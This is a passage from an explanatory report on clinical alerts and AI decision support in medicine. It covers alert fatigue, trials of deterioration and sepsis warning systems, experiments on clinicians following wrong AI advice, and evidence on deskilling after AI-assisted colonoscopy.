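The usual measure is the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss without following them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* puts the highest rates for medication alerts above 90%. Khan and Schnipper cite a large academic health system where inpatient clinicians saw 53,106 interruptive alerts a month and spent about 71 hours on them. A large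 organisation can absorb that total, but it averages less than five seconds per alert, which is too little time for almost anyone to weigh a clinical warning.

Clinicians who are careful and well rested can still have a high override rate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. If 90% of alerts are false, a perfect clinician would override 90% of them. The rate helps in judging how well clinicians handle alerts only if someone checks which overrides were mistakes.

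Bad alerts stay in use partly because the people who manage them judge them differently. One information systems specialist at Brigham and Women's told Khan and Schnipper that an alert accepted 20% of the time was "a really good" one. Staff there added alerts after safety incidents or to satisfy regulators, but they had little time to remove old ones, and changing an alert could take months.

### Whether fewer alerts work better

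Hospitals can remove many alerts without obvious damage. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of the doctors surveyed said they dismissed alerts without reading them. Their hospital then withdrew two types of non-critical warning, about 13,000 alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly, which suggests that those warnings had little effect. There was also no sign that prescribing improved, as it might have if having fewer alerts had led doctors to heed the rest.

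Filtering can reduce alerts even more. *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* reports that alerts fell from 74 to five per patient per day when software ignored brief or minor abnormalities, but the study could not show whether the filter also removed warnings of real deterioration. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* finds that tiered alerts, and software that learns which alerts to suppress, have worked only in single-site feasibility studies.

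Leaving alerts as they are also has risks. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and staff in some hospitals had deliberately switched alarms off. In the Pennsylvania survey, 59 of the 67 critics supported disabling the sepsis alert while the hospital redesigned it.

The most popular improvement among those critics, chosen by 40%, was an alert that didn't interrupt them, but they might respond to it less. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded much more to interruptive alerts about helping patients stop smoking than to quiet ones. As a compromise, it suggests keeping the interruption but limiting it to two or three appearances per visit, with longer gaps between them. That may work better for advice about smoking,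 which can wait until the end of a consultation, than for a warning of sepsis.

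## Warning systems tested on patients

Hospitals install warning systems so that fewer patients die or suffer lasting harm. Several groups have measured their effect on ordinary wards, and most found fewer deaths. The largest relative fall in deaths came with a coloured icon that nobody had to respond to, so the results support prompting less clearly than its supporters might hope.

### Alerts to a rapid response team

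In July 2026, *NEJM AI* published a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals run by RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey. The hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, the same score that did worse than pen-and-paper NEWS at Yale New Haven. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. According to Becker's Hospital Review, scores up to 30 are green and scores from 31 to 59 are yellow. A score of 60 or more is red, and the software then texts the rapid response team the main reason for the alert.

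The committee that designed the system chose to alert the rapid response team rather than the bedside nurse or attending doctor, to avoid delay and extra work for ward staff. A bedside nurse who received the alert would often have had to call the team anyway. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the system sends no alert if the patient is already getting intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

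RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals adopted the system. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of death were 18% lower (odds ratio 0.82). The unadjusted odds ratio is 0.76, so part of the fall came from a change in the mix of patients. An odds ratio of 0.82 lowers a 23.1% risk to about 19.8%, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients.

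The main hospital started in May 2023, three more followed later that year, and the rest had joined by March 2024. Staggering the start makes it less likely that one outside event explains the result, but this is still a before-and-after comparison, and care may have been improving anyway.

The text messages are also unlikely to have produced the whole benefit. The rapid response team attended 25.3% of high-risk stays before the change and 37.5% after it, or about 12 more in every 100. If those 12 patients had an average risk of death, fewer than three of them would have died without a visit. Saving them all would not quite explain a fall of 3.3 deaths per 100. The extra patients may have been much sicker than average, and the team may also have reached its other patients sooner. But the arithmetic is consistent with the researchers' view that staff education, greater awareness, alerts in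 the record and messages to the team all contributed.

Kaiser Permanente had already reported a similar result from northern California, with more people between the software and ward staff. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes a pilot at two hospitals where clinicians could see the scores on a dashboard. At the next 19 hospitals, Kaiser hid the scores from hospital staff to prevent alert fatigue and had specially trained nurses monitor them remotely.

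A remote nurse received an alert when a patient's predicted risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reached 8%, which happened about once a day for every 35 patients. At that threshold, the alerts identified about half of the patients who went on to deteriorate. The remote nurse read the record and contacted a rapid response nurse, who examined the patient and called the doctor. The doctor could start a rescue plan, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse then checked that everyone had followed through.

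The 19 hospitals joined the programme one after another between August 2016 and January 2019, and only the order of the first three was random. In 43,949 hospital stays, the patient's score reached the threshold. Where the programme was running, 15.8% of these patients died within 30 days, compared with 20.4% where it had not yet started. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme, a difference of 3.8 percentage points.

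Alerts could in principle save these patients but harm others. Weissman (2024) points out in *Moving from in silico to in clinico evaluations of machine learning-based interventions* that alerts "allocate resources toward some patients and away from others". Escobar looked for this harm among ward patients who never reached the alert threshold and found no increase in deaths.

It is unclear what the programme changed at the bedside, since vital-sign checks and treatments were much the same with and without it. Escobar could not rule out that a broad change in the hospitals' culture had lowered deaths. The comparison also included patients from the year before the first hospital joined. The study adjusted for trends over time, but adjustment cannot fully replace randomisation.

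There is little randomised evidence for this kind of routing. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found only one trial of deterioration alerts that randomised individual patients. In that trial, Kollef and colleagues sent automated alerts to a rapid response team. Patients with alerts went home sooner but were no less likely to need intensive care or to die in hospital. The trial was far smaller than Kaiser's study and could easily have missed a modest benefit.

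### Alerts to the patient's own nurse and doctor

Gallo and colleagues studied the Epic Deterioration Index at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's score reached 65, an alert went to the nurse and doctor already looking after that patient. The alert prompted them to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps, but it didn't require any particular treatment.

The researchers used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just below the alert threshold of 65 with those just above it. Patients whose highest scores are 64.8 and 65.2 may differ only by a slightly faster pulse, but only the second sets off an alert. If outcomes change abruptly at 65, the alert is the most likely reason. The method needs no randomisation, but its results apply only to patients near the threshold. For example, a patient who scores 90 may be so plainly ill that an alert adds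 nothing.

Of 9,938 patients on four wards, 963 had a highest score within seven points of the alert threshold. For patients at the threshold, the alert reduced the combined rate of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by an estimated 10.4 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 20.1. The researchers found no such difference at the threshold among patients whose scores the software had calculated without sending alerts. When they included patients more than nine points from the threshold, chance could explain the reduction.

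Deaths at Stanford were only 0.4 points lower, and the data are compatible with anything from 6.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher. A fall of three points is well within that range, so the result doesn't conflict with the fewer deaths found at RWJBarnabas, which used the same score. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't show that RWJBarnabas was right to bypass the ward.

Mount Sinai Hospital in New York sent alerts from its own machine-learning model to ward nurses and doctors or to a team of intensive care physicians. Mount Sinai's *Real-Time Machine Learning Alerts to Prevent Escalation of Care* (2024) gives the original hypothesis that alerts would reduce escalations, meaning moves to more intensive care. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* (2024) reports on 2,740 patients from four units. Patients whose staff received the alerts were instead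 43% more likely to have their care escalated, and more of them got drugs to support the heart and circulation. They were also less likely to die within 30 days.

The researchers did not assign patients at random, and the Covid pandemic ended the study early. With so few units, ordinary differences between their staff or patients could account for much of the result. The hospital later adopted a simpler arrangement on its step-down units, which care for patients who are stable but need close monitoring. The system ranks patients by urgency, and every day a team of intensive care doctors visits the 15 with the highest scores and advises the staff treating them. A list of fixed length gives the team a more predictable amount of work than a threshold would.

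The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia tested a much simpler alert on 60,055 ward admissions at five hospitals. The alert uses no machine learning and fires when a patient has two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The woman on the surgical ward, with a breathing rate of 22 and a systolic pressure of 108, has only the first sign, so she would not set off the alert unless somebody also recorded that she was confused.

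The software first logged sepsis alerts silently on every ward. Between 2019 and 2021, the wards switched in random order to visible alerts, which nurses and doctors saw in the patient's record along with a sepsis assessment to work through. Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts and 3.1% without. Yet the trial's main result is a 15% lower risk of death with visible alerts, and HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) also presents this as the main finding.

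Both figures can be right. In a trial like this, most patients with visible alerts enter late in the trial, and by then the pandemic had changed who was on the wards. On admission, 11.8% of the patients with visible alerts had Covid, compared with 5.2% of the others. Suppose that without alerts 2.8% of patients would die in the first half of a trial and 3.8% in the second, and that alerts cut both figures by 15%. If three quarters of the patients with alerts come in the second half and three quarters of the others in the first, about 3% of each group will die, and the lives saved by the alerts won't show in the raw totals.

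The adjustment is therefore legitimate, but the benefit depends on a statistical estimate of how death rates would have changed without the alerts. The trial's other results are less favourable. After similar adjustment, patients with visible alerts had 24% higher odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest, 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar treatment, and 30% higher odds of a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on.

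Staff treated more patients when the alert was visible. Among patients who met the rule, 14.4% received fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% when the alert was silent, and 81% received new antibiotics, compared with 72%. Overtreatment could explain some of the harm. Alternatively, the adjustment may not have fully allowed for sicker patients in the later months, in which case the trial overstates the harms and understates the lives saved. SCREEN is moderate evidence that prompting ward staff about sepsis reduces deaths, but it also suggests that the extra treatment may cause harm.

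### An icon that nobody had to answer

CONCERN, a system developed by a team led from Columbia University, predicts whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours by detecting patterns in nurses' checks and notes. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check more often and write more notes than hospital rules require, sometimes before any vital sign is clearly abnormal. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, report that CONCERN can predict deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other warning systems.

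The result appears as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. They can double-click the icon for details of the prediction. It doesn't interrupt anyone or specify an action, and the hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help.

CONCERN is therefore a passive display, and its success counts against the claim that a warning has to interrupt clinicians. But it doesn't fully support the view that AI should only provide information, because its icon, like SepsisLab's colours, sorts patients by urgency. Strict defenders of that view would leave the sorting to the clinician.

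Rossetti and colleagues randomly chose half of 74 hospital units in two US health systems to show the icon, and followed 60,893 hospital stays across both groups. The risk of death was 35.6% lower in the units with the icon, and the average stay was 6.6 days rather than 7.2. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* announced the findings, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025.

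NEJM Clinician gives the raw death rates as 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without, or one fewer death per 250 patients. This slightly overstates the benefit, because the units without the icon included 12 intensive care units and those with it only nine, so more deaths would be expected without it. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for this difference and estimated a 35.6% reduction in risk, which, applied to the 0.95% rate, is about one fewer death per 300 patients.

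This is still a very large effect for an icon, about twice the relative reduction that Kaiser found with remote nurses and a dedicated response team. One reason for caution is that the analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event (death, sepsis, cardiac arrest or an unexpected move to intensive care). A patient who moved to intensive care and died there a week later counted as a transfer. Unexpected transfers were about 25% more likely in the units with the icon, so the icon could have led to some deaths being left out of the count because they happened after a transfer.

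The published numbers limit how much this could matter. At the other units' rate, about 314 patients in the icon group would have died as their first event, but 181 did, a gap of 133. The icon group also had about 58 more unexpected transfers than it would have had at the other units' rate. Even if all 58 of those patients had died, the gap would shrink by less than half. But the 35.6% applies only to deaths without an earlier recorded event, and the effect on all deaths in hospital could be quite different.

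The icon may have worked because it gave doctors information they didn't already have. A doctor can see a pulse of 112 on the chart, but is much less likely to know that a nurse has gone back to the same bedside four times since midnight. In Amin and colleagues' model, advice should help most when the software's evidence overlaps little with the doctor's, as it does here. The trial didn't test this explanation. The icon can help the woman on the surgical ward only if a nurse is uneasy enough to keep checking on her and somebody then looks at the list.

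### Transfers and emergency calls as evidence

Deaths are rare enough that researchers also count how often a patient's care escalates. Across these studies the count went in every direction:

- At Mount Sinai, escalations rose by 43%.
- With CONCERN, the risk of an unexpected transfer to intensive care rose by 25%.
- At RWJBarnabas, visits by the rapid response team rose by half, while transfers to intensive care did not change significantly.
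- At Kaiser, the risk of admission to intensive care fell by 9%.
- At Stanford, the combined rate of emergency calls, transfers and arrests fell by about 10 percentage points.

Rossetti and colleagues found more transfers and interpreted them as early rescue, while Gallo and colleagues found fewer escalations and interpreted this as prevented deterioration. Both could be right about their own hospitals, since a transfer can mean that staff caught a problem early or late. But a measure can't show that a system works if a rise and a fall both count as success. Pennic writes that the steady rate of transfers at RWJBarnabas proves that earlier visits prevent unnecessary transfers, but the rate would also have stayed steady if the visits had no effect.

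Stanford's positive result depends on a combined outcome that excludes deaths. When Gallo and colleagues added deaths, the estimated benefit shrank from 10.4 points to 7.0, and the smaller benefit could be due to chance.

### Traffic-light warnings in Kenyan clinics

All of these systems monitor hospital patients who may deteriorate within hours. In a clinic, the patient goes home after a few minutes, so a warning is useful only if it arrives during the visit. At Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult uses an OpenAI language model to check the clinician's notes as the visit proceeds. The tool shows green if the model found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern that the clinician may open or ignore, and red for a possible danger to the patient. Only a red warning interrupts the clinician, who has to look at it before going on.

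In 2025, OpenAI and Penda compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. Patients whose clinicians had it did not recover significantly better than those treated without it. Part of the improvement may be in the notes, because the reviewers could judge only what the clinician had written down, and a tool that checks notes encourages clinicians to write fuller ones.

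The trial in real primary care clinics that Bergamaschi and colleagues cite showed a similar pattern. Neither result shows that such tools are useless to patients. Most people who visit a clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a benefit is hard to detect. If 4% failed to recover and the AI prevented a tenth of those failures, a trial would need about 36,000 visits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. There is good evidence that this kind of tool improves decisions on paper, but it is not yet known whether it affects patients' health.

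### What else the hospitals changed

The six hospital systems differ in how they delivered the warning, what came with it and how well the study could isolate its effect.

| System | How the warning reached staff | What came with it | Comparison | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWJBarnabas | Text to the rapid response team | Training, alerts in the record | Before and after, with staggered starts | 23.1% before, 18.6% after (high-risk patients) |
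| Kaiser | Remote nurse contacted a rapid response nurse | Remote nurses, response nurses free of other patients, care protocols | Staggered starts, mostly not random | 20.4% without, 15.8% with (flagged patients) |
| Stanford | Alert to the patient's nurse and doctor | Meeting and checklist | Patients just above and just below the threshold | No clear change |
| Mount Sinai | Alert to ward staff or intensive care doctors | Evaluation of the patient | Not random | Lower at 30 days |
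| SCREEN | Alert in the record for nurses and doctors | Sepsis assessment | Wards started in random order | 3.1% without, 3.2% with; 15% lower risk after adjustment |
| CONCERN | Coloured icon on the patient list | Existing rules unchanged | Units assigned at random | 0.95% without, 0.55% with |

Five of the six systems prompted someone, and each of the five paired the prompt with a response. Kaiser's response was the most extensive, with rapid response nurses who were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients. Such nurses might save lives even without a warning system, by asking ward staff which patients looked ill.

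None of these studies included a group in which the team made as many visits without the AI, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from the effect of the response. Suppose that 20% of high-risk patients die when a hospital has no programme, 17% die when a team visits patients whom nurses pick out with NEWS on paper, and 16% die when the AI picks out the patients instead. A study comparing the AI programme with no programme would find four fewer deaths per 100 patients, which could all be attributed to the software even though it accounted for only one.

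Duke's NEWS alert sent ward nurses a large number of messages but gave them no extra help, and deaths and transfers did not change significantly. At RWJBarnabas, a score that had performed poorly elsewhere went to people whose job was to respond, and deaths fell. These results suggest that the response matters more than the quality of the prediction. However, they come from different hospitals in different years, and Duke's alerts were so often wrong that a better score might have made them effective.

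CONCERN comes closest to isolating the software's effect, because the hospitals added no staff and changed no rules. But the icon could help patients only if nurses and doctors had the time and authority to act on it. A hospital with fewer nurses might benefit less from the same icon. The predictions might also be less accurate there, because overstretched nurses have less time for the extra checks and notes that the software relies on.

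This uncertainty matters to a hospital choosing what to buy. Escobar notes that Kaiser spread the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, which many hospitals could not do. Epic's score is already available to any hospital that uses Epic's records system, and switching it on is far cheaper than keeping a nurse available overnight.

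## What wrong advice and long use do to clinicians' judgement

The hospital studies measured the average effect of all a system's warnings, right and wrong. In experiments, researchers can isolate the effect of wrong advice by planting errors in what an AI tells clinicians and comparing the decisions they make with good and bad advice. Nearly all of these experiments are vignette studies, in which clinicians decide on written or pictured cases instead of real patients.

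### Experiments with planted errors

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with an AI's suggestions beside them. According to Sánchez, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

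*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers gave half the doctors unaltered recommendations and planted errors in three of the six recommendations for the other half.

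Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The group given flawed advice also put the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

The 14-point loss understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation because it includes the three cases with good advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the cases with bad advice was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice may have been nearer 40 points.

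Both experiments compare good advice with bad. They don't show how the same clinicians would have done with no advice, so a hospital can't use them to judge whether it would be better off without the software. Qazi's trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

### A label that the results contradicted

In practice, clinicians can sometimes find out whether advice was right by seeing what happens to the patient. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn from such feedback. They ran two online experiments about an invented disease and analysed the responses of 223 doctors.

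Each doctor saw 60 patients, one at a time. A supposed AI had labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 less sensitive. The doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since the drug worked equally well for both groups in one experiment and did nothing for either in the other.

| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug does nothing |
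|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels when choosing whom to treat. At the end they still thought the drug worked better for the "highly sensitive" patients, and in the second experiment they believed a useless drug had a substantial effect.

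Some of this is defensible. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In groups that small, chance alone makes recovery rates differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time, so one doctor's results couldn't rule out a modest real difference. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification may be sensible when a doctor knows nothing else about the disease. They also didn't tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI.

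The doctors' belief in the useless drug is harder to excuse, but it may have little to do with AI. In both experiments they gave the "highly sensitive" group a score close to 70, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many were probably rating how often treated patients got better and forgetting to compare them with untreated ones, a mistake people also make without any software.

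### Who follows wrong advice and who resists it

Clinicians don't always rely on AI this heavily. Küper and colleagues (2025) found that 223 dermatologists relied on it little, and the radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues tested gave its predictions too little weight. In practice at some hospitals, clinicians have rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes have not changed.

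Clinicians who rely only weakly on AI can still be misled by its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation that also had 223 participants and may be the same study. Correct AI support raised the chance of a correct decision tenfold, while wrong support reduced accuracy below its unaided level. "Tenfold" presumably refers to odds, so if 60% of decisions were right without AI, about 94% would be right with correct support.

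Clinicians' reported trust in AI is a poor guide to what they do. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and nine doctors to accept or reject an AI's advice on 21 written cases, and the advice was wrong in 11 of them. After each case, participants learned whether the advice had been right and gained or lost points.

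The clinicians accepted 84% of the AI's correct recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones, even though they rated their trust in the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff will reject AI advice they say they distrust.

This was a small pilot, and its result is not as bad as it may seem. Participants made the right choice in 66% of cases, whereas rejecting all the advice would have been right in 52%. They never gave a diagnosis of their own, and most nurses don't routinely make one, so some probably accepted wrong advice because they had no alternative diagnosis.

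Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Clinical expertise was the factor studied most often, with mixed results. AI improved experts' and non-experts' performance about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two.

The findings on wrong advice are more consistent. Experts were less likely to follow it in two studies, and clinicians confident in their own ability were less likely to in a third. But knowledge of AI had no effect on performance in one study and was associated with worse performance in another, which is consistent with the result from Qazi's trained doctors.

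*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* points out that junior staff can gain the most from a correct alert and lose the most from a wrong one. Restricting AI to senior clinicians would therefore avoid much of the harm but also lose much of the benefit.

How easily a clinician can check the advice probably matters too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as checking becomes harder. A dermatologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the mole again, but the doctors in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* had only a label and a list of recoveries. Explanations could make checking easier, but they sometimes make wrong advice more persuasive.

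The evidence for all of these patterns comes largely from artificial conditions. Only two of Jackson and colleagues' 45 studies took place in real clinical practice, and 12 used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers had chosen.

### Whether the effect is special to automation

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. A specialist's confident misdiagnosis or an error in a referral letter could also have lowered the scores of the doctors in Qazi's trial. On this view, the trial shows that doctors use the information in front of them, which is usually what a patient would want.

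If clinicians defer equally to AI and to colleagues, a hospital's main task is to make the AI's advice more accurate, as with any other reference. If they defer more to AI, even an accurate system needs extra safeguards.

A trial could separate automation bias from the general effect of wrong advice by giving doctors the same wrong advice and changing only its stated source. One group would believe that it came from an AI, another that it came from a specialist colleague, and a third would get no advice. Suppose the unadvised doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly, those who believe the advice came from a colleague 50%, and those who believe it came from an AI 45%. Wrong advice would then lower accuracy by 20 percentage points whichever source was given, and only the further five-point drop in the AI group would be automation bias in the strict sense.

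Such a trial should also include correct advice. Doctors who follow an AI more readily will gain more from it when it is right, and a comparison limited to wrong advice would not measure that gain.

The evidence so far gives some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Vinas and colleagues had already run their experiments with anonymous internet users, without presenting the labels as the work of an AI, and got much the same results. But the two versions also used different kinds of participants, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the labels' source. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which clinicians with negative attitudes to AI accepted advice more often when they believed a person had given it.

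AI could still be a special case for reasons a short experiment would miss. A clinician may check less after months with a system that is nearly always right, and one flaw in a widely used product can mislead staff at hundreds of hospitals. Fear of being sued for overruling a correct AI may add to the pressure to agree.

### Weighing right advice against wrong

Researchers plant many errors in the advice because they would otherwise need far more participants. The share of wrong advice was 30% in Dratsch's experiment, 50% for the misled group in Qazi's and 52% in Choudhury's. Average results from experiments with so many errors exaggerate the harm from a system that is seldom wrong.

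Let *G* be the percentage by which right advice reduces clinicians' errors, *L* the percentage by which wrong advice increases them, and *w* the share of advice that is wrong. The software reduces errors overall if (1 − *w*) × *G* is greater than *w* × *L*, which means if

*w* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the benefit of a right suggestion (*G*) was 58.8% and the harm of a wrong one (*L*) was 86.6%. Software would therefore reduce the total number of errors if it were wrong less than about 40% of the time (58.8 ÷ (58.8 + 86.6)).

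The next table compares two hypothetical doctors who each make ten errors in every 100 prescriptions without software. One responds to advice as people did in that experiment, and the other copies every suggestion.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Errors per 100: doctor responds as in the experiment | Errors per 100: doctor copies everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 20% | 7.0 | 20 |
| 50% | 11.4 | 50 |

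When 5% of the advice is wrong, a doctor who copies all of it does almost as well as one who still exercises some judgement, so a hospital that counted errors would hardly notice the difference. If the software gave wrong advice on one prescription in five, the copying doctor would make 20 errors per 100 prescriptions and the other doctor seven. Copying therefore does most of its harm when the software gets worse or is used for patients whom it handles badly.

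Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used an AI that had performed well on its test images but was right about only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from a hospital. This 43% error rate was genuine, though it would look contrived in an experiment with planted errors. The AI's feedback improved the accuracy of 94 radiographers and student radiographers overall, but not when the AI was wrong. Students also did no better with it on images that showed an abnormality.

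The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. When 5% of the advice is wrong, right advice prevents about 13 errors for each one that wrong advice adds, so the added errors would have to be about 13 times as harmful on average to cancel the benefit. This could happen if most of the errors prevented are minor but the software occasionally suggests a fatal dose.

It also assumes that the software goes wrong on cases of ordinary difficulty. Real systems often fail on hard cases, many of which a clinician would have got wrong anyway, so real errors may do less harm than planted ones. In a hospital, test results or a colleague may also expose a mistake before it reaches the patient. But participants in an experiment know researchers are watching them and don't have a full ward to look after, so they may be more careful than they would be at work.

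These figures don't carry over to ward alerts, most of which are false but usually do less harm than a wrong prescription.

### When the AI stays silent

Clinicians can make errors of omission when they rely on the software to alert them to problems. Sánchez reports that clinicians reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI had missed a cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which doctors became worse at detecting breast cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support. In another, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel) when an AI was marking growths on the screen, possibly because they were leaving part of the search to the software.

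Clinicians catch some of what an AI misses, as the radiologists did with unflagged clots in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study. But a radiologist has to read and report on every scan, whereas a busy nurse may not go back to a patient between routine checks if no alert arrives.

In the earlier example of a ward with 1,000 patients, 20 will deteriorate. Suppose nurses would notice 12 of them without software, and the hospital then installs a weak score that catches five. If the nurses still notice 60% of the other 15, staff find 14 patients in total. If the nurses check less because they expect the software to page them, they might notice only 40% of those 15. Staff would then find 11 in total, one fewer than without the software.

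A strong score can make up for more complacency. If it flagged 16 of the 20 patients, staff would find more than before even if nurses noticed none of the other four. This assumes that somebody acts on every alert, and Duke's experience with NEWS shows that this is far from certain.

Prompts probably carry a greater risk of errors of omission than plain information does, because staff who are used to receiving them can assume that a patient without one is fine. A hospital that sends prompts therefore needs to follow the patients who never set off an alert. Escobar did this at Kaiser Permanente, and the results were reassuring.

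Vignette studies are poorly suited to measuring errors of omission, because anyone given a case to judge already knows that it needs attention. On a surgical ward at two in the morning, the difficulty is that nobody is thinking about the patient.

### Colonoscopy after AI

Long use of AI may also change how clinicians perform without it. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, because it has a standard measure of performance, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

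Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI for spotting growths in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years.

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI arrived to 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The rate with AI was 25.3%. The AI therefore appeared to help when the researchers compared examinations from the same months, but doctors using it did no better than they had before it arrived.

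Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. They suggest that some of this gain may come from doctors performing worse than usual when the AI is off. If so, the trials overstate how much the software helps.

The Polish result has several other possible explanations. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors may have been more rushed or tired, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The researchers did not know the reason for referral in more than a third of cases.

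The detection rate also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. Chance could explain the change among the men. Part of the overall fall could have occurred because a few doctors had an unusually good three months and then returned to normal.

It is also unclear whether patients were much worse off. Clinicians found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful change.

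Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), doubts that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. Someone used to seeing growths marked on the screen might search less actively when the marks are missing. That would resemble an error of omission, and it might fade soon after the software is removed.

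van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's own title, describe a more benign possibility that they call skill reallocation. Doctors may practise spotting growths less and put more attention into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. The authors of the letter regard this as dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that staff need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as a source of hypotheses rather than a definitive result.

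### Later studies and the next generation

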